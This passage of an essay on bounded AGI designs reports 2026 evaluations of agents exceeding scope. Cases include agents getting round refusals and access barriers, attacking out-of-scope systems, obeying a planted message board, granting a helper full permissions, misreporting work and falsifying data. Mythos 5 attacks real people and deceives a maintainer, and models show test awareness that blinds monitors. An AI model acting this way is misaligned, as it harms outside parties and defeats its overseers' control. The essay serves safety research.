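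The same problem affects the proofs. Taylor's bound covers the actions a quantilizer selects and assumes that nothing else in the system acts. If the search that ranks those actions can itself affect the world, the bound does not cover the search's effects. Arbital's proposed limit applies to the whole system, including any optimiser it creates inside or outside itself, but nobody has a working measure of that total.

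### Keeping the system from modelling minds

One proposal would leave an AGI very good at physics and engineering but restrict its understanding of minds. Arbital calls it a "behaviorist genie", after the psychologists who avoided discussing inner mental states. The uploading example uses this design.

The restriction could prevent several problems at once. A system with only a crude model of its programmers would find it much harder to deceive or manipulate them. It could not simulate people in such detail that the simulations might be conscious and suffer. It would be less able to reason about other superintelligences that might try to influence it. If the restriction also covered the system's own mind, the system would find it harder to improve itself. Arbital lists this among the few known restrictions that might make an AGI safer without making it useless for a pivotal act.

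Designers could try to limit how a system models minds in two ways. In a cleanly designed system, a monitor would detect when a problem was becoming one about minds and allow only approved, simple models of them. Alternatively, designers could build a system from known algorithms that cannot improve themselves and give it little ability to model people.

A monitor would have to recognise every attempt to model a human, including models of the many things that people partly affect. For example, to predict whether the cauldron will still be full at one o'clock, the broom may need to consider whether Mickey will come in and use the water. Human inspectors could approve each new subject instead, but they couldn't keep up with a system that proposed one every second. The monitor would also need a test that shows whether a model is detailed enough to be a person and that withstands a search for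 loopholes, but no such test exists.

Even if all this works, a system that barely understands people will be worse at working out what they meant by an order. That weakens one of the main advantages of a task AGI, which is that it can ask its user questions before and during a job. The system would still need most of the other safety measures. Christiano could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but thought this so unlikely that researchers should leave it until they had run out of urgent things to think about.

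## Do trained AI systems keep to the task they are given?

Quantilizers and impact penalties would change the rule a system uses to choose its plans. The developers of today's leading AI systems mostly take a simpler approach. They train a general agent, give it a job and state the job's limits in its instructions. In 2026, developers and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often such agents go beyond those limits.

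Much of the evidence comes from cybersecurity tests. Typically, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a "flag". It is not supposed to attack anything outside that network. Testers often switch off the filters that stop public versions of a model from helping with attacks, to measure the model's full ability. Agents may go beyond their task much more or less often in everyday use than they do in these hard tests.

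### What OpenAI measured before releasing GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish a "system card" with a major new model to report its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in situations where an agent might exceed its authority.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model has just refused a command as unsafe | Retrying it or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
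| An access error or policy warning blocks the way | Getting round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking challenge is extremely hard, and an easier system outside the task also holds a flag | Mounting a substantial attack on the other system | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges the agent to act improperly | Following the board's instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Any unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
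| The same office work, with written rules on when to ask the user | Any unintended outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every row. OpenAI built the refusal and barrier tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained on them. In the hacking test, Astra captured the proper flag only 1.3 per cent of the time, so in nearly every run it left the job unfinished and still didn't attack the easier system, which is how a task AGI should behave. But that test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

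OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had both models redo the last turn of each, while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent). It flagged milder behaviour far more often, in 13.62 per cent of Astra's attempts and 19.46 per cent of Sol's.

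In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing software tests. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission on the systems it was connected to, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. The case resembles a problem on Yudkowsky's 2016 list, in which a car-painting AI builds a second AI that keeps going.

The improvement from Sol to Astra may be smaller than the drop in serious flags implies. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Excluding the cases where either model showed this awareness made little difference, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. A second problem is harder to correct for. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning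 is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

### The model OpenAI held back

Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model sometimes carried on with a job without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. It also behaved more deceptively than the previous version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters.

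The model had improved in one respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the job is done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because having to ask for permission is itself an obstacle. Training that rewards an agent for getting past a broken tool or a missing file may also teach it to get past an access check.

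These press reports give no failure rates, so they don't show how far short the model fell. By December, AISI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the later model succeeded in every completed run, taking a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. The test measured hacking ability and gave no rate for out-of-scope actions.

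### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in simulations of hard cybersecurity challenges. In each, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the agent's tools, so the agent could not reach any real system. AISI also switched off the model's cyber filters.

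It then counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of the challenge, getting harmful code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

This reverses the order in OpenAI's own tests, where Astra kept to its task better. Both results could be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI put one neighbouring system within the models' reach, whereas AISI left a whole simulated internet apparently open. A model that has learned to stay out of one may not stay out of the other, and a single "scope-keeping" score would hide that difference.

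The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In early AISI results included in OpenAI's card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent figure is well below the 29.2 per cent AISI published later, perhaps because the two come from different sets of runs, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

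Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never asked. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Yudkowsky listed the ability to ask questions as an advantage of a task AGI, but the advantage disappears if nobody is there to answer and the system doesn't wait.

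AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are simulated, the 29.2 per cent figure is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

### Incidents on the real internet

AISI based its simulations on real cases, including one of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which seven models attempted challenges on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. The agents had real internet access to download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

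Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with restricted access because of its hacking ability, was responsible for 17 of them. They occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, compared with 1 of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough estimates because the runs weren't fully independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

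In October, AISI reported on why Mythos 5 had done this. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model could describe an attack as harmful and then carry it out. When it misstated whether a target was real, it always erred towards "simulated". AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

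Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The replays started partway through the run, so 83 per cent isn't the rate to expect from a fresh start. But the gap between the models is large, and they all began from the same situation.

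Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases and found none as severe. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It shows that such incidents are rare overall, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no comparable opportunity, so it does not show how often they happen when the model has one. Forkast reports that one internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting, but only after it had broken in.

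The best-known incident also happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking challenges. OpenAI published its findings alongside a separate investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

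### Why did the agents go further?

One explanation is that training rewards results. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning keeps acting as if it were still being rewarded. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to achieve a goal, including unintended ones, so he predicts that misbehaviour could become more severe as systems become more capable, unless developers change the training.

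AISI's simulations fit this prediction, since the rate rose from zero to 6.3 and then 29.2 per cent across three successive OpenAI models. METR's finding about the scorer also fits. OpenAI's own tests don't, because the more capable model kept to its limits better. Bengio's account is compatible with this result, since developers also reward models for behaviour that human raters approve of, and Astra may have had more or better training of that kind. But successive models differ in too many ways for such comparisons to isolate the cause. To isolate it, researchers would have to vary only the amount of reward for results.

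Some misbehaviour also has no obvious connection to finishing the task. In a simulated research task reported in OpenAI's card, the evaluator Apollo Research found that Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Bengio might attribute this to imitation, since the people who wrote the training text were pursuing their own goals. Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rate because the model's output indicated awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on its reasoning setting.

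Unclear instructions are a second possible cause. OpenAI attributes overreach in coding partly to models reading instructions too permissively and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. According to OpenAI's account of the incident in AISI's July evaluation, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In Anthropic's four incidents, noze reports, no prompt stated which systems were in scope.

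If unclear instructions are the main cause, a plain prohibition should remove most of the behaviour. The fall from 12 to 0.4 per cent in AISI's simulations is strong evidence for this. Written rules also cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions in office work from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent. However, Sol got round 64 per cent of the barriers in OpenAI's test even though it had seen them. The Mythos 5 experiments are less decisive than they look, because a model told that its target is a real person hasn't necessarily been told to leave that person alone. They are better evidence against the explanation that the model didn't know the facts than against the explanation that its limits were badly drawn.

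Clearer instructions would only partly solve the problem, because users would struggle to list every method an agent shouldn't use. Someone who hires a decorator doesn't have to forbid breaking into the neighbour's house for paint. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it previously wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

Others blame the tests. The software developer Simon Willison found the July behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed open internet access and disabled the filters. He was more surprised that the agents had no network sandbox. AISI acknowledges that it misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it had to leave the intended scope to succeed. Such faults are common. In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot from a supposedly offline run. Mint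 reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In the December test, a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

If this explanation is right, agents should rarely go out of bounds when the task is solvable, the network is sealed and the usual safeguards are on. The serious-flag rate of 0.063 per cent in ordinary coding work is consistent with that. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. A fault in the set-up creates an opportunity, but it doesn't explain why only some models take it. In the July evaluation, the five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, although some of them may have lacked the skill.

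All three causes probably contributed. The wording of the instructions seems to explain much of how often agents overstep, but it can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the models that replayed its transcript. That gap must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training.

### Why this doesn't test a bounded design

GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 are general agents, and in these tests their work was limited mainly by instructions. None of the tests involved a quantilizer, an impact penalty, MONA's one-step training or a Scientist AI, all of which would build a limit into the system itself. Astra's failure rate therefore doesn't measure how well these designs would work.

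The tests also don't check whether a system stops once its task is done, so a system could pass every test in OpenAI's table and still act like the broom that goes on fetching water after the cauldron is full. Agents in the hacking tests overstepped while the job was still unfinished, and often while it looked impossible.

The results are relevant to any bounded design that developers build by training a large neural network, since they would have the same difficulty getting the system to adopt the intended limit. They are especially relevant to designs that rely on human approval. An agent that mistakes an automated message for consent has made the kind of prediction error that Christiano's pseudo-genie has to avoid, and has made it when a person's answer mattered most.

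A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with ordinary rewards and one with a built-in limit, and give both the same hard task, instructions and opportunity to leave the intended scope. Farquhar and colleagues made this kind of comparison for MONA, but with two-step tasks and a small grid environment. Nobody has reported such a comparison for an agent that works for hours with real tools.

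## Would a limited AGI be useful enough?

Even if a developer built a limit that worked, people would still need a reason to use the limited system instead of an unlimited one. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe may also be too weak to prevent one, because prevention may require the abilities that the limit was meant to exclude.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act would do

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that there are no "weak" pivotal acts. Such an act would keep every other developer from building a dangerous AGI, yet a "passively safe" system could carry it out, meaning a system too weak to do great harm whatever it was aiming at. His standard of safety is low, since he would accept an AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

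1. There is a time limit. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world with an AGI, five others will be able to. If the big developers all hold back, that only postpones the problem, unless hardware and software stop improving everywhere.
2. A harmless system doesn't remove the time limit. A sponge is very safe, but owning one doesn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
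3. Somebody must therefore use an early AGI to do something large enough to stop the others. Melting all GPUs is Yudkowsky's slight overestimate of the power this would take.
4. People can't do any such thing unaided, or they could do it now. The system has to find a plan that they could not have found.
5. People can't check that plan well enough to make it safe. If they can foresee everything a plan will do, the system that produced it is much weaker than they are in that field.
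6. Useful abilities bring dangerous ones with them, just as any system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.
7. Developers can't practise the act itself, because nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at melting the world's GPUs. They have to train on safer, cheaper tasks and hope that good behaviour carries over along with the ability.

Yudkowsky concludes that any system able to do the job could also kill everyone. Its safety would have to come from its design, just as a nuclear reactor core avoids meltdown only while its controls keep working.

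This argument rules out making an AGI safe by keeping it weak, but it doesn't rule out a powerful system with a goal it can finish, which is what MIRI had wanted to build. Nor would it apply to a mild optimiser or an impact penalty that worked, but by 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to get one working in time. He considered a correctable AGI less hopeless than a sovereign, but still "lethally unworkable".

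Falling prices give the first premise some support. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and many more groups could afford it.

The same premise is in tension with Yudkowsky's present campaign for a halt. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post whose author is not an alignment researcher, cites the campaign as evidence against the premise. It argues that training a frontier model has become far more expensive since 2022 and depends on hundreds of thousands of people working together, so governments that were serious about preventing it could do so for more than two years. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had denied only that restraint could last for ever. But if governments can hold developers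 back for even a decade or two, an AI does not need to, and a much weaker system might be useful in the meantime.

The evidence for the sixth premise is mixed. The same post notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and that a model improves at those skills much faster than at everything else. Another commenter expects training to improve other skills more as companies train on more kinds of problem, since language models began to generalise only when developers trained them on text from across the internet. Developers can evidently make one skill stronger than another, so a useful ability might appear some time before a dangerous one, but they can't be sure that the dangerous one won't appear too.

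### Does anything have to be decisive?

Christiano answered a week later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepting about half of the list. He agrees that AI systems could take control from humanity abruptly and irreversibly, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would be hard to achieve. But he thinks the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act is misguided, because the risk can fall a long way without any single pivotal act.

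Aligned systems could, for example, advance alignment research or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough that governments respond. They could also use up what Christiano calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. If aligned systems had already fixed most of the world's insecure servers, an unaligned one would find fewer to take over.

How much such partial measures achieve depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the world faces a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of five years. Its chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If many small improvements together halve the yearly risk, that chance rises to 77 per cent, even though no single improvement was decisive. If the yearly risk is 90 per cent, halving it raises the chance from almost nothing to about 5 per cent. People who think the yearly risk would be that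 high have good reason to look for something that ends the danger at once.

Like Critch, Christiano objects to giving one actor so much power, since a laboratory that could restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond. He also thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to succeed, even though a policy change on this scale would be historically unusual.

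Christiano's reply relies on gradual progress. He expects that before any system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones will have transformed research, so people would face the hardest problems with much better help than they have today. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* judges that four years of progress fit this view better than Yudkowsky's. As Christiano predicted, developers train models on large numbers of short tasks, and scientists use them as collaborators. But one commenter pointed out that Christiano had made mistakes too, and reported that Christiano now gives only a 40 per cent chance to a slow take-off, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

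There may also be a middle range of ability, in which a system is clever enough to be useful but not clever enough to deceive people from inside a sealed box. Such a system might write the alignment textbook that ten brilliant mathematicians would produce in 20 years, and experts would check it. The range could be narrow, though, because writing the textbook and hiding a flaw in it take much the same understanding.

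### Why tools might lose to agents

A limited system also has to compete in everyday work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools (in Karnofsky's sense) in the market because they are faster and cheaper, and that they will become more intelligent because acting helps them learn.

The market argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slowest part comes to dominate the total time. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes over a task and a person takes another ten to approve the result. Removing the person would double the speed. If a better AI does its part in one minute, the total falls only from 20 minutes to 11, and removing the person would make the process 11 times as fast. Keeping a person involved therefore means giving up a larger speedup as the AI improves.

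People may also stop adding anything to what the AI can do alone. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and chose among them. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including trivial ones such as clicking on the wrong square. Players now mostly prepare openings for the program.

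A less familiar argument, from Gwern, is that agents learn better than tools because they can choose what to look at next, while tools learn from whatever data people give them. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, by heating samples and seeing which ones melt. If it picks temperatures at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to get within about a degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs about ten. AlphaGo shows a similar advantage on a larger scale. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself, partly because those games produced positions that no human game had contained.

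Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose to only report its conclusions, so it can do whatever a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance. A developer might accept somewhat worse performance to avoid the ways an agent can go wrong.

Much of what Gwern counts as agency is also fairly harmless, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to spend on a calculation or which example to learn from next. A Scientist AI could make many of these choices without acting on the world. AlphaGo was an agent only on a Go board. Gwern's examples are strong evidence that learning systems benefit from directing their own attention and experiments, but weaker evidence that they need to run long projects without approval.

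A planning tool might also recommend turning it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, someone asks such a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to have the AI carry it out. The person can refuse, but a rival who agrees will get the job done sooner. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not anyone wants agents.

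### What safety costs a competitor

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers lose by making a system safe, which can include slower work, more human labour or tasks the system has to refuse. Suppose a careful developer could reach an important capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18. If limiting the system made the work take 50% longer, the careful developer would lose its entire six-month lead, and with any longer delay the rival would get there first.

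But competition doesn't always remove human control. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents. Airliners still carry pilots, although he thinks it's unclear whether they make flights safer. A rule that binds every company also removes much of the competitive penalty for limiting an AI, because no company gains an advantage by ignoring the limit. Plenty of successful software, such as the spreadsheet, still does nothing until its user acts.

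An unreliable limit also has a commercial cost. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its task, and a competitor able to train an equally capable agent that did could have sold it then.

### Agents and specialised systems by 2026

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI need not be general to be extremely useful. On a fixed budget, a system built for a few tasks should do better at them than one built for every task. They point out that it is no longer hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever.

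They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real problems share a good deal of structure, so a general model won't necessarily do worse on them than a specialised one. Their proposal also wouldn't limit an AI's domain. They want a system that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important, and it could learn something dangerous as easily as something useful.

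Specialised systems have had some striking successes, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures without pursuing any project of its own. Yet many of the achievements that *From AGI to ASI* lists from 2025 and 2026 are hard to classify as the work of either specialised or general systems. One system improves candidate algorithms over many rounds, and has found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for chips. Another looks for new uses for existing drugs by running tournaments between hypotheses. Both use general language models inside a search that people set up for a particular purpose.

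Other items on the list involve more independent work. AI systems translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the widely used Linux operating system, and drafted fixes.

This record supports Gwern on autonomy. Developers and their customers have chosen systems that work for long periods without asking for approval, even though a person could in principle have approved every step. It gives much less support to the idea that usefulness requires an open-ended goal. The Bun project ended when the translation worked, and its owner didn't need the system to go on to translate other people's software. The record also suggests that breadth is valuable, since developers so often use general models for specialised jobs. A general model with a bounded job comes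 close to a task AGI, provided it stays within the limits of that job.

### Alignment research as the job

If early AI systems could do alignment research, they might make later ones safe without anyone carrying out a pivotal act. OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning much more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured and gave it four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before anyone could tell whether the plan would work.

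Work on the idea continued after the team ended. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers had mitigated ten target failures. It compared their work on seven of these failures with that of 28 human researchers. This is a much more concrete result than OpenAI had in 2023. Target failures suit an automated researcher because somebody has already decided what the problem is.

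It is less clear how researchers would study problems that nobody has identified yet. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers the problem of an AI that deliberately behaves well to fool its programmers. He argues that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first show up after it. By then, researchers would be studying systems that might be hiding things from them. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study those problems with systems they can trust.

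OpenAI now aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The 2023 plan was for an *alignment* researcher, but this one would do AI research in general, including work to make models more capable.

#### Where the job ends

Some alignment research consists of bounded tasks. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* suggests training models to detect reward hacking, check whether other models describe their own actions accurately, and find examples of behaviour that worries researchers. A developer could ask for a method that halves the rate of a specific failure on a specific test, using no more than a week and a fixed amount of computing power. That comes close to Arbital's definition of a task, as long as the system doesn't look for extra computers to improve its chances.

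"Solve alignment" has no such end. Each new model may bring new problems, and more experiments will nearly always raise confidence a little. A developer can divide this aim into thousands of bounded tasks, as Drexler would, but a person or an AI system still has to choose the next one. If people choose, they may become the slow step that Gwern describes. If an AI system chooses, it has the open-ended job that dividing the work was supposed to avoid, even if every system working under it stops on time.

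An automated researcher would also need access to valuable resources such as models, training code and a lot of computing power. The agents that left their permitted networks in 2026 did so while trying to solve difficult problems, which make up most of research.

#### Checking the results

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment research, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. Mathematics offers the best examples. The achievements listed in *From AGI to ASI* include a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. A person can then trust a proof without trusting whatever wrote it, although someone still has to check that the theorem means what it is supposed to.

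Security research is also fairly easy to check, since a claimed flaw either lets someone in or doesn't. *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* reports that models were already much better at this work than its author, but that as of April 2026 he would understand basically everything they could do if they explained it. A commenter doubted that this would hold for a pivotal act, because people might need months or years to understand a design for nanomachines and to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs.

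Many claims in alignment are harder to test than a proof or a security flaw. Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method will keep the next three generations of models honest. Experiments can show that the method works on today's models, but the claim is about models that don't exist yet. If the claim is wrong, people may find out only after relying on the method.

A dishonest author makes checking harder still. Suppose reviewers catch 95 per cent of honest mistakes in research papers. An author who understands the reviewers can include only the kinds of error they miss, so the 95 per cent rate no longer gives any assurance. Yudkowsky's point about checking is strongest here, and he notes that nobody could fully foresee the plans of an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. Christiano's experience of research, by contrast, is mostly with people who want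 their work to be right.

Today's systems may fall between these cases. Some commenters on the same post described current models as seeking *apparent* success, which needs no hidden plan. Looking successful is almost the same as being successful when there is a reliable test, but a tired reviewer judging a long argument can approve work that only looks successful, which brings back the problem of approval by mistake.

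#### Speeding up both sides

Christiano accepts that AI will speed up work on capabilities as well as on alignment. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research, so people won't face a rapidly improving AI with only what they know now.

But speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that, at today's pace, building a dangerous AGI would take ten years and working out how to align it would take twenty. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the AGI arrives after one year and the solution after two. Alignment would finish first only if it sped up more than twice as much as capabilities. With a thirtyfold speed-up for alignment and a tenfold one for capabilities, the solution would take eight months and the AGI a year. Governments would also have only months to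 respond, instead of perhaps a decade.

A developer can influence the ratio of safety work to capabilities work through the jobs it assigns. The same automated researcher can look for hidden goals in one model and make the next model's training more efficient. Limiting the scope of each job does not determine how many of the jobs serve safety. Some work serves both purposes, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

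According to *From AGI to ASI*, the automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows when bottlenecks will slow it down. If faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again, progress could accelerate sharply. A plan that relies on several generations of models, each helping to align the next, would then have to get through those generations very quickly.

### Findings that would move each side

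Yudkowsky's argument would fail if somebody described a job that a demonstrably weak system could do and that would permanently stop every dangerous AGI project, but nobody has. People who accept Christiano's view give this little weight, because they don't think the risk has to end in one step. They would learn more from whether a country or an industry had measurably lowered its risk with weaker systems, for instance by closing security holes faster than attackers could find them.

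Researchers could directly test the claims about checking by asking an AI system for many alignment results, telling it to plant a serious flaw in half of them, and having AI-assisted reviewers try to identify the flawed ones. If reviewers continued to succeed as the systems became more capable, Yudkowsky's fifth premise would look much weaker. If their success fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing, developers would have little reason to trust automated alignment research outside the areas where a computer can check it.

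Christiano's hopes also depend on safety methods carrying over from each model to the next. A sudden jump in ability that broke several methods at once would be strong evidence against his view. The lack of such a jump so far is some evidence for it, but *AGI Ruin* predicts that the methods may fail late. In Yudkowsky's analogy, human goals served genetic fitness for most of our history, then quickly diverged from it when technology such as contraception arrived.

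A company could test Gwern's argument by giving the same model the same year's work twice, once acting alone and once with people approving each important step. The comparison would have to include the damage from deleted files, unauthorised purchases and break-ins as well as the hours saved. If the supervised arrangement did equally well, tools and closely supervised agents could survive in the market without special protection. If it fell further behind with every new model, they would probably need a law that applied to everyone.

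## Which organisations are pursuing limited designs

Very few organisations have put serious money into designing general AI systems with built-in limits. LawZero, which has the clearest programme, aims to build a highly intelligent system with no goals of its own. Microsoft has promised an AI that stays within limits, but advertises its models mainly on performance and price. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to keep powerful AI behind a mathematical gatekeeper, and now mostly funds tools for checking what AI systems produce.

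| Organisation | What it limits | Stated aim | Money and staff | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Agency | An honest predictor without goals, used first to guard other companies' agents | Over US$35 million by August 2025, then up to C$300 million from two governments; about 40 staff in July 2026 | A mathematical safety case and experiments on existing models; first working products planned for 2027 |
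| Microsoft AI | Domain and agency, in its stated aim | "Humanist superintelligence" that people control | No budget or headcount in its launch statement | Models for reasoning, coding, cybersecurity, images and speech |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Originally, how people could use powerful AI; now, which AI-written results they accept | Mathematical guarantees for software and control systems | £59 million, ending in 2027 | Early application projects; an open-source toolkit in development |
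| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Mostly access and permissions, not the design | General agents, including an automated AI researcher at OpenAI | OpenAI alone valued at US$852 billion in March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini |

### LawZero

Bengio began work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024 and launched it in June 2025. It is a non-profit that grew out of Mila, the AI research institute he founded in Montreal. LawZero aims to limit a system's range of actions and its pursuit of goals, but not its intelligence.

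Published accounts of LawZero's initial funding differ. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in Canada in November 2026, gives the figure as $40 million without naming the currency. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported LawZero's own figures of US$30 million at launch and more than US$35 million by late August 2025. The $40 million is probably the original US$30 million in Canadian dollars.

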